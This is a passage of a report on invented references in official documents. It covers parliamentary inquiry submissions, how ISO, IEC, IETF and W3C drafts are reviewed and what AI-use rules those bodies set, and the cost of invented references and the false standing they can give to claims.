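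An invented study can reach parliament without appearing in a submission. In October 2023 a Facebook post claimed that a University of Tasmania study had found wind turbines dangerous to whales. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 6* recounts that the claim spread to the national media and to parliament before the *Illawarra Flame*, a local news service, found that the study was fabricated. The senators who described the episode did not attribute it to AI, and checks aimed only at AI-written submissions would have missed it.

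### The Guardian's analysis of parliamentary inquiries

The cases above came to light one at a time. Guardian Australia searched more widely, examining submissions to Australian parliamentary inquiries. Its article of 1 September 2026, *'Scary': how misinformation and AI hallucinations are infiltrating Australia's parliament*, reported that at least 39 submissions had references that appeared not to exist. More than 100 contained web links with a tag that ChatGPT adds to addresses. Committees had already cited some of the affected submissions in their reports.

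Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026), a French-language summary, describes the 39 slightly differently, as documents that either misreport research or invent references. If that is right, some of them may misreport research without inventing any references. Pieuvre also quotes a professor of regulation and governance at the Australian National University, who warned that parliamentarians could make decisions based on evidence that does not exist.

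The journalists searched for the cited works and checked links for a ChatGPT tag, but both methods miss some cases. A search can reveal an invented reference whatever its origin, but failing to find a work does not prove that it never existed. The tag shows that somebody took a link from ChatGPT, not that ChatGPT wrote the submission. It cannot reveal the use of other chatbots, or of ChatGPT by someone who deleted the tag or included no links.

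The two figures should not be combined, for instance to conclude that more than a third of AI-assisted submissions contain invented references. A tagged link often leads to a real page that the chatbot found on the web, and an invented reference may have no link. Some of the 39 may have no tags, and people may have used AI to write many other submissions to the inquiries without leaving a trace.

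Neither figure is a rate. The climate inquiry alone published 243 submissions, so 39 across several inquiries is probably a small share of the total. However, 39 is a minimum, and how committees used the submissions would matter more than the share.

The most serious finding on that question is that committees had cited affected submissions, but a committee can cite a submission without relying on its invented evidence. The climate committee did so when it listed Rainforest Reserves Australia among the groups that wanted a public register of lobbyists. It reported the charity's opinion correctly, and that opinion does not depend on the Oakey Wind Farm. If the committee had repeated a claim about contamination from turbines, its report would have contained a false statement of fact.

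To measure the damage, someone would need to sort each citation of an affected submission by what the committee used it for. Where the committee used a factual claim, they would also need to check whether other evidence supported it and whether a recommendation depended on it. This would be manageable for 39 submissions. Until somebody does it, the analysis is good evidence that committees' safeguards fail, but weak evidence that invented references have changed their recommendations.

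### Keeping the benefit of AI help

Pye warned senators against dismissing AI-assisted submissions without considering them. He said AI could help people who would otherwise struggle to put their views to parliament.

This is a serious argument, because consultations have never been equally open to everyone. A mining company can pay a policy team to read a 200-page proposal and answer it in the expected form. A night-shift cleaner may want to tell the same inquiry that the last bus leaves before her shift ends, but she may have only one free evening and write English as her third language. A chatbot can explain the proposal to her and turn her notes into a clear page, which gives the committee information that no company would have provided.

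Global Research's staff, who analyse consultation responses, also see this benefit. In *What do we do when ChatGPT writes in?*, they say AI helps people express their ideas clearly and opens consultations to more people. But they have also seen submitters use AI in ways that weaken their responses. They think they can often recognise ChatGPT's writing by its formatting and frequent use of dashes and quotation marks, though they expect this to become harder.

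To decide which submissions to trust, a committee needs to know whether the sources behind a claim exist and support it, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Writing style would be a poor basis for the decision. It would count against a cleaner who used AI to correct her English, and let through a lobbyist who wrote fluently but pasted in an invented study.

The cleaner's account of the bus timetable needs no academic source. The risk arises when she asks a chatbot to make her page more persuasive and it adds three studies of shift work. A committee could reduce that risk by saying in its invitation that personal experience counts as evidence, that references are optional, and that submitters should include only sources they have opened. This would take almost no work, and submitters would have to do less than many of them probably expect.

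Committees could then do most of their checking when they decide what to use. If each of the 243 climate submissions had 15 references, as one from Rainforest Reserves did, the secretariat would have 3,645 to look up, far too many for a small staff. But a report relies on only some of the factual claims in submissions. Staff could open the study behind each claim the report relies on and cite it alongside the submission, so readers can check it too.

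If staff cannot find a source, they could ask the submitter for a copy, and leave out the claim if none arrives. They should keep the rest of the submission, since it may still be sound, as Colbeck said parts of the Bard submission were. Staff should look more closely at a submitter who cannot produce several of the sources, especially one who files dozens of submissions a year, since the same faulty material may be in all of them.

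Accusations against named people or firms need checking before a committee publishes them. Once they are published, the accused cannot sue over the submission, and the claims may spread before anyone corrects them. The secretariat could send the passages to the accused before publication and ask for a response. Few submissions make such accusations, so this would add little delay.

The climate committee's idea of penalties addresses only part of the problem. Penalties may deter people from knowingly inventing studies to mislead a planning authority, which is a kind of fraud, but somebody who believed a chatbot has made a mistake. If the rules do not clearly separate the two, a campaign group with a lawyer will probably keep filing submissions, while the cleaner may decide that writing to parliament is not worth the risk.

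## Technical standards drafts: where AI-written text enters and what standards bodies allow

Standards bodies also depend on volunteers, but theirs write the standard itself rather than comment on someone else's text. Most work for companies, universities or government agencies with an interest in the result.

No one has publicly confirmed an invented reference in a published technical standard. But since early 2026, participants in the IETF, a large standards body, have complained that AI-written emails and drafts use up reviewers' time. Whether an invented reference in such a draft could reach a published standard depends on who opens the references before publication.

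### From proposal to publication at ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for most industries, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic equipment. Their members are national standards bodies. Both organisations share a rulebook and take drafts through much the same stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who is likely to look at the references |
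|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or a committee suggests a standard, and the committee's member countries vote on whether to start | Hardly anyone, since the proposal may be only an outline |
| Working draft | Experts whom the national bodies nominate write the text | The experts, who often use the cited standards in their own jobs |
| Committee draft (optional) | Member countries send comments, clause by clause | National committees, though most of them concentrate on the requirements |
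| Enquiry draft | All member countries can vote, usually for 12 weeks, and some also ask their public for comments | The widest group of readers, and staff editors who check the form of the references |
| Final draft (sometimes skipped) | Countries vote yes or no | Mainly the staff editors |
| Publication | ISO or IEC sells the standard | Engineers who have to apply it |

An enquiry draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes from countries active in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A country that votes no has to give technical reasons, and it would have a good reason if the draft required a document that nobody could find.

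AI-written text can enter a standard in the first working draft or much later, through comments. Commenters use a form to propose replacement wording, and a committee with hundreds of comments to settle may paste in a new paragraph along with its references. Fewer people will have read that paragraph than the rest of the draft. Editors can look up a cited ISO standard in ISO's own catalogue, but they are less able to judge a journal article in the bibliography.

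### From upload to RFC at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical rules for much of the internet, including those for email and web traffic, and publishes them in numbered documents called RFCs. It has no formal membership, so anyone can write and upload a proposal, called an Internet-Draft. John Levine (2026) pointed out in *AI disclosure*, an email to the IETF's general mailing list, that for the occasional draft, all anyone knows about the contributor is "his, her, or its mailing address".

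An Internet-Draft can appear online without anyone checking its references. It expires after six months unless the author renews it. Until a working group adopts it, it has "no IETF status", according to Mark Nottingham's *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, a set of slides for the IETF's July 2026 meeting in Vienna. But an unadopted draft looks much like an adopted one, so an outsider can easily mistake one person's idea for the IETF's position.

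A working group discusses one subject, mostly by email. If it adopts a draft, it revises the text, often for years, and then its chairs make a last call for objections. A volunteer called the shepherd answers standard questions about the draft. One is whether readers can obtain its normative references, which are the documents engineers must read to apply it. A second last call goes to the whole IETF, and a steering group reviews the result. Any of these people could check a reference, but they are mostly looking for technical faults.

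References probably get their most methodical check at the end, when staff at the RFC Production Center, part of the RFC Editor, edit the approved text and ask the authors about citations that don't match the published record. They also hold back an RFC while any draft it depends on is unfinished, so an invented draft in the normative list would delay publication until somebody asked about it. The staff could not fix the reference themselves. Carpenter (2026) notes in *Principles and Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* that they make only editorial changes and that the authors must approve the final text.

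### What happens if a required document does not exist

The European Union's AI Act shows how a faulty standard could affect a law. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For example, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy without giving a number or a test. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the details. Companies do not have to follow the resulting standards, but if the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

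If one of these standards required makers of hiring software to measure errors "in accordance with EN 99123" (a number invented for this example), and no such document existed, a careful company could not run the test, so it could not claim to follow the whole standard. It would have to argue from the Act's general wording that its software was accurate enough, which costs more and is less certain. A less careful company might choose a test that its product would do well on and claim to comply. An inspector would have no text to check either company's claims against.

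The Act would still be in force, but the presumption would depend on a test that nobody could carry out. CEN and CENELEC would have to agree on a correction, and the Commission would have to list the corrected version. The IETF also cannot edit a published RFC, so it lists known errors separately and issues a new RFC when the text has to change.

The AI Act standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC sent out the first draft standard, on quality management, for enquiry and said they aimed to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. To save time, they decided that these standards could be published after a successful enquiry without a separate final vote. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready.

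Skipping the final vote is understandable, but it gives countries one less chance to read the text after the committee has dealt with the comments, when late additions go in. This makes the assessment that the Commission must carry out before listing a standard more important.

### Why no case has come to light

For normative references, review is a fairly convincing explanation. Engineers who build software from an RFC need the documents it relies on. Companies often start building and testing while the group is still discussing the draft, and a missing document would stop them. Such references are also easy to check. RFC numbers run in a single series, so an invented title with a plausible number will usually lead to a real RFC about something else, and anyone who looks it up will see the mismatch.

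Review much less convincingly explains the lack of reported cases among informative references, such as a journal article that a draft cites as background, because engineers can build the product without reading the article. Academic reviewers are at least as expert in their subjects, yet they miss invented references even at top conferences, as Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem found in *Phantom References* (2026). It is more likely that nobody has checked the background references in standards.

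No one appears to have published an audit of the references in standards or drafts, although every RFC and Internet-Draft is public and software could do much of the checking. ISO and IEC drafts circulate mainly inside committees, so outsiders are less likely to find mistakes in them.

ISO says a standard usually takes about three years to develop, so many of those published in 2026 began as drafts in 2023, when fewer people wrote with chatbots. An invented reference in one of this year's drafts might not appear in a published standard until 2029. For now, the most likely place to find one is an Internet-Draft that no working group has adopted. It would do little harm there unless someone cited the draft as a standard.

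### The complaints of February 2026

On 7 February 2026 Nick Hilliard told the IETF's general mailing list that a couple of his working groups were receiving "AI slop emails". He said the emails were badly thought through and seemed to come straight from a chatbot. When people objected, the senders replied with odd politeness, either admitting serious misunderstandings or denying that anything was wrong. Kathleen Moriarty's reply, *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups* (2026), includes Hilliard's message.

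Hilliard did not object to AI as such, and thought it useful for people who struggle with English. But he expected AI replies to wear specialists out, because a sender can produce one in seconds and a specialist still has to read and answer it. Moriarty said she tells her students that she cannot be the first person to read their assignments, because AI text that the student has not read usually takes her much longer.

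Neither of them mentioned invented references, but these create the same imbalance. A model writes a reference in a second or two, and a reviewer may need several minutes to confirm that the source doesn't exist.

By July, according to Nottingham, groups were "being flooded with AI-generated drafts", though he gave no figures. He argued that the effort of writing a draft is no longer as good a sign that its author is serious. The IETF's openness may therefore have become a weakness. He also released instructions for AI assistants that help people take part in the IETF. Under these instructions, the assistant should rely on real sources that a reader can retrieve, with "no invented citations", and leave it to a human to send the text and defend it.

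#### Disclosure, and whether people would lie

Bob Hinden suggested requiring authors to disclose when they used AI tools to write an Internet-Draft, but not an email. Levine (2026) replied that the people with the worst AI-written drafts would lie. He expected that some would not know English well enough to understand the rule, and that others might have an employer who pays a bonus for publishing an RFC. He did not object to asking, but wanted the IETF to be ready for people who ignored the question.

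Brian Carpenter (2026), a former chair of the IETF, proposed adding two boxes to the upload form. One would ask whether the authors had used AI, and the other whether they had personally verified what it produced. He thought a box on the form would cause no harm or shame.

The second question is more useful for checking references, because a reviewer can't tell from an honest yes to the first whether the sources exist. But an author could truthfully claim to have verified a draft after reading it for sense, without opening a single source. The question would need to mention references explicitly.

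#### Whether an AI error differs from a human one

George Michaelson asked what should happen if somebody discovered undisclosed AI use late, for instance during the authors' final check before publication. Carpenter answered that if an error had got through both last calls, the shepherd and the steering group, he saw no difference between an AI's mistake and a person's.

That view is reasonable for assigning blame, since the same authors are responsible either way, but it is less helpful for deciding what to look for. A tired engineer may cite an outdated version of a standard or get a date wrong, but rarely makes up a document with a title, number and publisher. Reviewers who expect only human slips may correct the date on a reference without noticing that the document does not exist.

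#### Copyright

Internet-Draft authors give the IETF rights to use their text, which they can do only if they hold those rights. Phillip Hallam-Baker argued that the IETF might have to refuse AI-written drafts, because someone who prompts an AI does not know whether the output infringes another person's copyright. Levine (2026) called this an excellent point and said the IETF had been lucky so far to avoid third-party complaints about borrowed text.

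A later message in *AI disclosure* (2026) quotes Levine on why the law is unclear. Copyright allows two people to write similar things independently. Companies that copied the basic software of IBM's personal computer relied on this by using programmers who had never seen IBM's code. A language model may have trained on the text its output resembles, and Levine asked whether that connection was enough to count as copying.

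Job Snijders raised both concerns together, asking who could know what a model had hallucinated and where it had taken the rest from. A reply in *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups* (2026) said that authors cannot know. This is too pessimistic about references, because an author who may be unable to trace where a sentence came from can always try to open the document it cites.

### The draft by Farrell and Feng

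In *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions*, Farrell and Feng (2026) write up their disagreement over an AI-assisted email and look for common ground. Chong Feng, who is not a native English speaker, had used AI to express his ideas, and Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin recognised the style and stopped reading. Their proposals cover emails, slides, online comments and chat messages. They exclude the text of Internet-Drafts and RFCs, to which further rules on rights apply, so the proposals would not directly govern references in a standard. However, *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), a blog post from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes the document as covering drafts as well.

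Farrell lists signs that make him suspect AI, such as excessive praise for the previous message and long, hard-to-follow blocks of text. He is more disturbed by the lack of uncertainty. People who use AI seem not to ask what others meant, perhaps because the tool picks one meaning and continues. If he cannot tell whether he is really talking to the sender, he thinks the only rational response is to treat the message as spam. He concedes that this will stop working if many people use AI or if the signs disappear.

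Feng says he has an AI assistant scan his mailbox for relevant discussions but reads the original messages himself. He decides what he thinks, sometimes asking the assistant for the best counter-argument, and only then has it draft a reply in English. He checks whether the draft says what he meant, and may send it back several times. He finds that the drafts tend to hedge where he would take a side.

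Their joint list of risks includes discussions based on outdated or "even hallucinated material". They say senders need to check their messages and may have to know the subject very well to do so. That is true of technical claims, but Feng's way of working can miss invented references, because a person can confirm that a paragraph expresses their opinion and still overlook a citation that the model added to support it.

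The two authors disagree about whether it would be good if AI-assisted messages became impossible to recognise. They make recommendations they call extremely tentative: that people form a position before using AI, check that the output matches it, be open about the method, and accept polite questions about it. They are more certain that the IETF needs guidelines, because without them people may lose confidence in email discussion altogether. The second version, from 6 August, also records objections from the mailing list. One person said a ban would not work, and another said declarations of AI use could become as common and useless as cookie banners.

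The document has no official standing, and Farrell does not expect it to become an RFC. Still, according to APNIC's post, the wider debate moved within about two years from a strong presumption against AI-written text to suggestions that careful use may be a net benefit.

### Who answers for the text of an RFC

Carpenter's proposed rules for RFC authorship are more relevant to references. Under his draft of 3 August 2026, the listed authors would remain entirely responsible for any AI-generated content, and they could not credit an AI tool as an author. Using AI to correct grammar or translate would be no different in principle from using a spelling checker. That comparison is imperfect because a chatbot, unlike a spelling checker, can alter citations.

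An earlier version said that authors "must" disclose it if AI had created a substantial part of the document. In June Carpenter softened "must" to "expected", and he marks the whole sentence as an open issue.

Martin Thomson instead wanted to ban such notices because, in his experience, people use them to avoid taking responsibility for their words. Eliot Lear (2026) replied in June that honesty requires authors not to take credit for work that isn't theirs, and that readers will want to know where a text came from if an AI agent turns out to have misbehaved. But he agreed with Thomson that authors should take responsibility for their words, and suggested that the form they fill in before publication should ask them to confirm that they do.

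Thomson has a point about references. If an engineer cannot find a required document, a confirmation from a named author gives them someone to ask, while a notice that AI wrote part of the RFC would not help. Either would come late, though, because Carpenter's guidelines apply only to the approved text that goes to the production staff, not to the drafts that working groups spend years reading.

### The ISO and IEC guidance of 2026

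ISO and IEC have gone further and written common guidance for all their committees. ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026), a notice from the American member of ISO, announced Version 2.0 of the guidance on 29 June. The guidance divides AI tools into three groups by who supplies them: individual tools, which experts find themselves, either free or through a personal subscription; tools that a national member provides under a secure company licence; and tools that ISO or IEC provides.

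| Use | Individual tools | National member's tools | ISO or IEC tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming and research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting emails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recording, translating or transcribing committee meetings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correcting or editing the text of a draft for clarity | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Making or editing charts of research data in a draft | No | Maybe | Yes |
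| Translating a draft to help people understand it | No | Maybe | Yes |

"Maybe" means the answer can depend on trials and members' decisions. AI may therefore edit a draft standard only if the tool comes from ISO, IEC or, in some cases, a national member.

The rules are less clear on whether AI may write a new clause. The list of uses includes only improving existing text, but IEC and ISO call the list illustrative. A separate rule bans AI-generated text from their content unless the expert uses one of the licensed tools "as permitted", which seems to allow more than editing.

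IEC and ISO divide responsibility for AI use among several parties. Users of individual tools bear all the risk. National members must make sure that the tools they license comply with copyright law, keep information secure and do not train on user input. Committees should verify the output of the licensed tools, and experts may not let AI attend, participate or make decisions in their place. For research, IEC and ISO tell experts to "check the sources and underlying materials". They do not say who should check a finished draft's sources and materials, and they do not require experts to tell the committee that AI edited the text.

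The three groups are a sensible way to protect confidential drafts and copyright, but they do not match the risk of invented references. A secure licence stops a company from training on a draft, but it does not make the model more accurate. The EU's cybersecurity agency also blamed editing for the faulty footnotes in its report. Research, the task in the table most likely to produce an invented reference, is allowed with every kind of tool. An expert may ask a free chatbot for studies on battery fires and type the results into a draft by hand, and the only safeguard is the instruction to check sources.

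### How the rules loosened

The earlier versions were stricter about text. IEC (2024) banned AI-generated text and images from its content in October 2024 unless they came from a tool provided by its secretariat. ISO banned them in March 2025, and its main rules made no exceptions. It had no licensed tools to offer committees at the time, though an annex said they might be available later. Until then, ISO tolerated ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini "for information purposes only", and experts could not use the translation program DeepL even to read a draft in their own language.

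The 2026 version gives ISO's experts the exception that IEC's experts already had, and extends it to tools from national members. This is probably sensible, because experts who work in a second language had a strong reason to break a total ban, and a committee would seldom have found out. The instruction to check sources has been in all three documents, in almost the same words, since 2024. IEC and ISO have changed which tools people may use, but have not added a step to confirm that people checked their sources.

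### W3C's position

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for web pages and browsers, leaves the use of AI to individuals. The W3C Advisory Board's *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (24 March 2026) makes each person responsible for their own output, with or without AI. The board sees benefits in using models to build demonstrations, write tests, look for gaps in a standard and think of names. The risks it lists include copyright, leaks of confidential information and "subtle falsehoods, which are hard to spot". It also warns that models are unlikely to help with a technology that does not exist yet, since their training data will not include the latest discussions. Draft standards often describe such technologies, and models invent references most often for the newest documents.

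W3C's *Advisory Board publishes Position Statement on AI in Standards Work* describes the statement as the board's first public position statement and the result of conversations between AI enthusiasts and sceptics. The statement represents the board's views and does not bind W3C or its members. Some participants want to use AI for much more than spellchecking. W3C's *Call for Participation in AI Driven Web Standards Specification Community Group* (2025) invited people to explore AI systems that help to write and evaluate web standards, while leaving judgement and consensus to humans. Anyone with a free W3C account can join the group.

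## How invented references weaken oversight, and how far the evidence goes

Nobody has found an invented reference in a published technical standard, so the evidence of harm comes from courts, ministries and parliaments. There, invented references credit researchers with work they never wrote and waste the time of people who check them. They may also give false claims official standing, delay new rules and lower public trust, but the evidence for these effects is thinner.

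### The cost of checking

A chatbot can write a submission with 20 references in about a minute. If a committee received 100 such submissions and an official needed ten minutes to look up each reference, the 2,000 checks would take about 333 hours, or almost nine weeks of full-time work. Those checks would only establish whether the sources exist.

Checking three references in each submission would take only 50 hours and would catch most of the submissions with a large share of false references. In the Rainforest Reserves Australia submission, where seven of 15 references were false, three picked at random would include at least one false reference 88% of the time. But if a submission has one invented reference among 20, three checks will find it only 15% of the time. In scientific papers, most of the growth in invented references has been in papers that contain only a few.

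American judges complain about the lost time, but those quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) did not say how many hours they lost. In Texas, Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo received a brief whose only real case was one the other side had supplied. She wrote that her court, one of the busiest in the country, had "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations. Lee Dunst, a magistrate judge in New York, found five nonexistent cases in a motion. He then had to study earlier rulings on lawyers' misuse of AI when he should have been "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure".

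Legal fees give a rough idea of how many hours lawyers can spend dealing with false citations. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their false citations. If that covered only lawyers' time at $500 an hour, it paid for 119 hours. A parliamentary secretariat cannot recover its costs this way.

The burden on courts is therefore real, though poorly measured. It is harder to show that this burden has weakened their decisions. A secretariat that spends nine weeks looking up references probably reads less of the other evidence, but nobody has documented an inquiry where this happened.

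### How a false source gains standing

Suppose a campaign group cites a figure for bird deaths at wind farms from an invented study. A parliamentary committee repeats the figure in its report, with a footnote to the group's submission. A newspaper then attributes the figure to the committee, and a planning department quotes the newspaper. Each repetition makes the figure look more respectable and adds another document that a reader has to open to discover that the study does not exist.

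Something similar happens in academic work. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, examined a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations on Google Scholar. When he asked the free version of ChatGPT to find it, the chatbot replied that the paper existed and pointed to a web page from a journal that had cited it. Tay also explains that some library systems turn such a citation into what looks like a catalogue record, from which a reader can request a copy. No official decision depended on this paper, but the example shows how repeated citation can make a nonexistent source pass a casual check.

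The Moonlight Range wind farm is the closest anyone has come to tracing false evidence to a government decision. At the Senate hearing, Michelle Ananda-Rajah told Rainforest Reserves Australia that its false evidence had "led to the cancellation of a wind farm". She had also asked whether the Queensland government contacted the charity about the doubtful material before cancelling the project. The charity's vice-president said not to his knowledge, RenewEconomy reported. His answer doesn't show whether the submissions influenced the decision, because officials would have had no reason to call whether they ignored the submissions or believed them.

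The deputy premier denied considering the submissions at all. A director of the company behind the project told Beavan that misinformation was having "a real impact" on projects like his. He has an obvious interest in blaming misinformation, and he did not identify a false source that had changed the decision.

False material has reached official decisions by other routes. The false quotations in two American judges' rulings came from the judges' own staff, and the fabricated study of wind turbines and whales reached the Australian parliament through the media. In no known case has anyone traced an invented source from a submission, through an official report, to a decision that depended on it. Such a case would be hard to find, because ministers seldom list the studies behind the reasons they give for a decision.

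### Delay and lost trust

South Africa's draft AI policy is the clearest case of delay. The minister withdrew it 16 days into a planned two-month public consultation. His response contributed as much to the length of the delay as the invented references did, since he could have corrected the reference list, much as the US health department did for its report on children's health, and let the consultation continue. Withdrawal was arguably more honest, because nobody had yet checked which proposals had evidence behind them.

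The minister said that the episode had damaged the draft's credibility. He may well be right, but he cited no measurement. *New sources of inaccuracy* lists the effect of hallucinations on trust among the questions for future research. It also notes that studies of AI disclosure have had mixed results on how accurate readers think a text is. These results are only a weak guide here, because a label saying that a journalist used AI is very different from news that a ministry cited studies that do not exist.

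General surveys don't settle the matter either. Downie reports that about 74% of Australians are concerned about misinformation, but people can worry about false Facebook posts without having heard of invented references.

It is easier to see how individuals lose credibility. The judge in Minnesota excluded Jeff Hancock's whole declaration, including the parts with genuine sources. In November 2026 one of Canada's expert witnesses in a climate lawsuit brought by young people said he had used ChatGPT to help compile his sources and had "failed to validate one of them". His admission led to questions about his credibility, according to The Energy Mix's *Expert’s Credibility Questioned After AI-Generated Sources Surface in Youth Climate Trial* (2026).

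Invented references do not necessarily reduce public trust in courts or ministries. An experiment could test this by giving all participants the same policy and telling some of them that journalists had found invented references in it. Another group could be told this and also that the government had withdrawn the policy the next day. Prompt withdrawal might reassure people that the system works, or convince them that the problem was worse than they had thought.

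### Scholars credited with work they never wrote

Invented references often name real people, as they did in Deloitte's reports for Newfoundland and Labrador and for the Australian government. A scholar named as the author of an invented study appears to support a claim she may think is wrong, in a document that officials may act on. To get the reference corrected, she has to find out about it, prove that she did not write the study, and persuade the document's publisher to change it. This harm is easy to overlook because researchers usually benefit from being cited.

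The Australian Senate lets people reply formally when a submission reflects badly on them. Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* lists two replies under Rainforest Reserves Australia's submission to the climate inquiry. One, from the American sociologist Robert Brulle, arrived on 28 October 2025, ten days after Guardian Australia published its investigation. The other, from the Australian Conservation Foundation, arrived on 17 March 2026, a week before the committee's report was due. Anyone who relied on the submission before those dates could not have seen the objections. A researcher whose name was only attached to an invented paper might also struggle to show that the submission had criticised her.

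Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in hallucinated references on arXiv were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match any known researcher, so some of the false credit goes to people who do not exist. Where there was a match, the researcher tended to be prominent, and male names were 6.4 percentage points more common than in comparable real references.

The genuine references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent researchers. Zhao and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but think the effect on genuine references matters more because there are many more of them. A few extra citations make little difference to a famous professor. The person who loses out is the lesser-known researcher whose real paper the author would otherwise have found, and nobody can identify that researcher from the invented reference.

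### Who approved the documents and who found the errors

| Document | Who wrote or approved it | Who found the error |
|---|---|---|
| Brief in *Mata v. Avianca* | Two lawyers | The airline's lawyers |
| Filing in the English homelessness case | A barrister and a law centre | The council's lawyers |
| Expert declaration in Minnesota | A professor and the state's lawyers | The plaintiffs' lawyers |
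| Ruling in the CorMedix lawsuit | A federal judge and his staff | A defence lawyer |
| Brief on Izzeddin Daghra's detention | Justice Department lawyers | The judge |
| US teen pregnancy grant notices | The health department | The plaintiffs |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | A department, its minister and Cabinet | Journalists |
| US report on children's health | A government commission | Journalists |
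| Australian welfare review | Deloitte and a department | An academic |
| Newfoundland and Labrador health plan | Deloitte and the province | Journalists |
| Report by the EU's cybersecurity agency | The agency | Outside researchers |
| Submission drafted with Bard | Academics, then a committee that published it | The firms it accused |
| Wind farm submissions in Queensland | A charity | Journalists |
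| List of sources on an algal bloom | A member of parliament | Government scientists |

Outsiders exposed the error in 12 of these 14 cases. Most of these outsiders had a lawsuit to win, a story to publish or a reputation to defend. ACS's *Australian academics caught in generative AI scandal* names Deloitte among the four firms that Bard falsely accused in 2023, two years before Deloitte delivered the welfare review, which contained invented references.

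The South African draft went through the most layers of approval, and its invented references survived them all. Adding another approver to such a process would probably achieve little unless that person's job was to look up the sources.

However, the table is a biased sample, because newspapers don't report an invented reference that a ministry editor deletes before publication. The 14 cases show that internal review can fail, but they don't show how often it succeeds.

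ArXiv is an exception, because Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that its moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators do not systematically check references, so they probably rejected these manuscripts for other faults. An estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references still got past them. A government department could produce a comparable figure by recording how many references its editors reject.

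### Citation errors before language models

People cited sources badly long before chatbots existed. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* opens with a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources may be misquoted, unreliable and "occasionally even imaginary".

The best measurements of citation accuracy come from medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared statements in medical texts with the sources cited for them. The studies covered 32,074 statements published between 1984 and 2022, almost all before ChatGPT. About 16.9% of the statements were wrong in some way. In one minor error, an author wrote of "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In 8.0% of the statements the error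 was major, which usually means that the source did not support the statement at all. The error rate had not improved since the 1980s.

These figures depend partly on how researchers count. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, had put the total at 25.4%. But some of the underlying studies reported only the number of references, and authors often cite the same reference more than once. When Baethge and Jergas allowed for this, they got 17.0% from the same 28 studies. Results still varied widely between studies, and the two researchers advise against relying on the exact figure.

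By comparison, Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical journal articles, were hallucinated in August 2025. Serious misuse of real sources seems about 30 times as common, though the comparison is rough because one figure counts statements and the other counts references. If the worry is that official decisions rest on false evidence, misused real sources deserve more attention than invented ones. It is unknown whether government reports are better or worse than medical journals.

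Invented references add to the old errors, so they can still do harm. Tests of legal research tools found that language models also produce unsupported references.

People can also easily blame AI for a human mistake. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled on *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer could not explain them, but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that part. The court struck out the citations and related arguments, referred her for possible discipline, and said that lawyers must check their sources whether or not they use AI. It did not decide where the fictitious cases had come from, but Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reported that a tracker of AI incidents listed *State v. Smith* under generative AI.

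Defenders of the affected documents also point out that correcting the references usually leaves the content intact. Deloitte's revised welfare review listed 127 of the original 141 sources, according to *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report*. The department described this as "a small number of corrections", and the recommendations stayed the same.

Finally, the exposed cases are evidence that outside scrutiny works. Journalists caught the South African draft before it had legal force, and the plaintiffs in the teen pregnancy case persuaded a judge to block the new grant rules. The Senate committee's final report criticised Rainforest Reserves Australia for its use of AI, and the charity is now defunct, according to RenewEconomy. But the public learned about the charity's wind farm submissions about five months after the government cancelled the project.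 Outside scrutiny protects a decision only if somebody checks in time, and journalists and opponents never check most official documents.

### Whether anyone was reading the evidence

If a tenth of a report's sources can be removed without changing any recommendation, those sources may never have mattered much. That may be acceptable where the recommendations were based on something else, such as Deloitte's examination of the department's software. Otherwise, it suggests that the writers reached their conclusions first and added references afterwards.

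Academics also cite papers they haven't read. Tay points to a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of those who cite a paper have read it, while the rest probably copy the reference from someone else.

Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) raises the same suspicion about the US grant notices. It argues that the false citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence and none was available. That argument fits the requirement to teach body literacy. But Crosscheck overstates the ruling when it says a judge found that the health department had built its policy on nonexistent citations, because Judge Cooper relied mostly on other faults.

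An invented reference shows that everyone who approved the document did so without opening that source, unless a chatbot garbled a genuine reference during editing. An ordinary citation error does not show this, because the author may have read the real study carelessly. People were already approving documents without opening the sources before AI exposed the habit.

It has also made the habit more dangerous. Before chatbots, an official with no evidence for a new requirement could leave the sentence without a reference, cite something weak or make up a study. A careful reader would notice the missing or weak reference, and few officials would risk their careers by inventing a study. Now a chatbot can fill the gap with what looks like strong evidence, and the official may not realise it is false. Anyone who looks up the source will find the problem faster than before, but everyone else will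 be more confident in the claim than they should be.

### How much of this concerns AI rules

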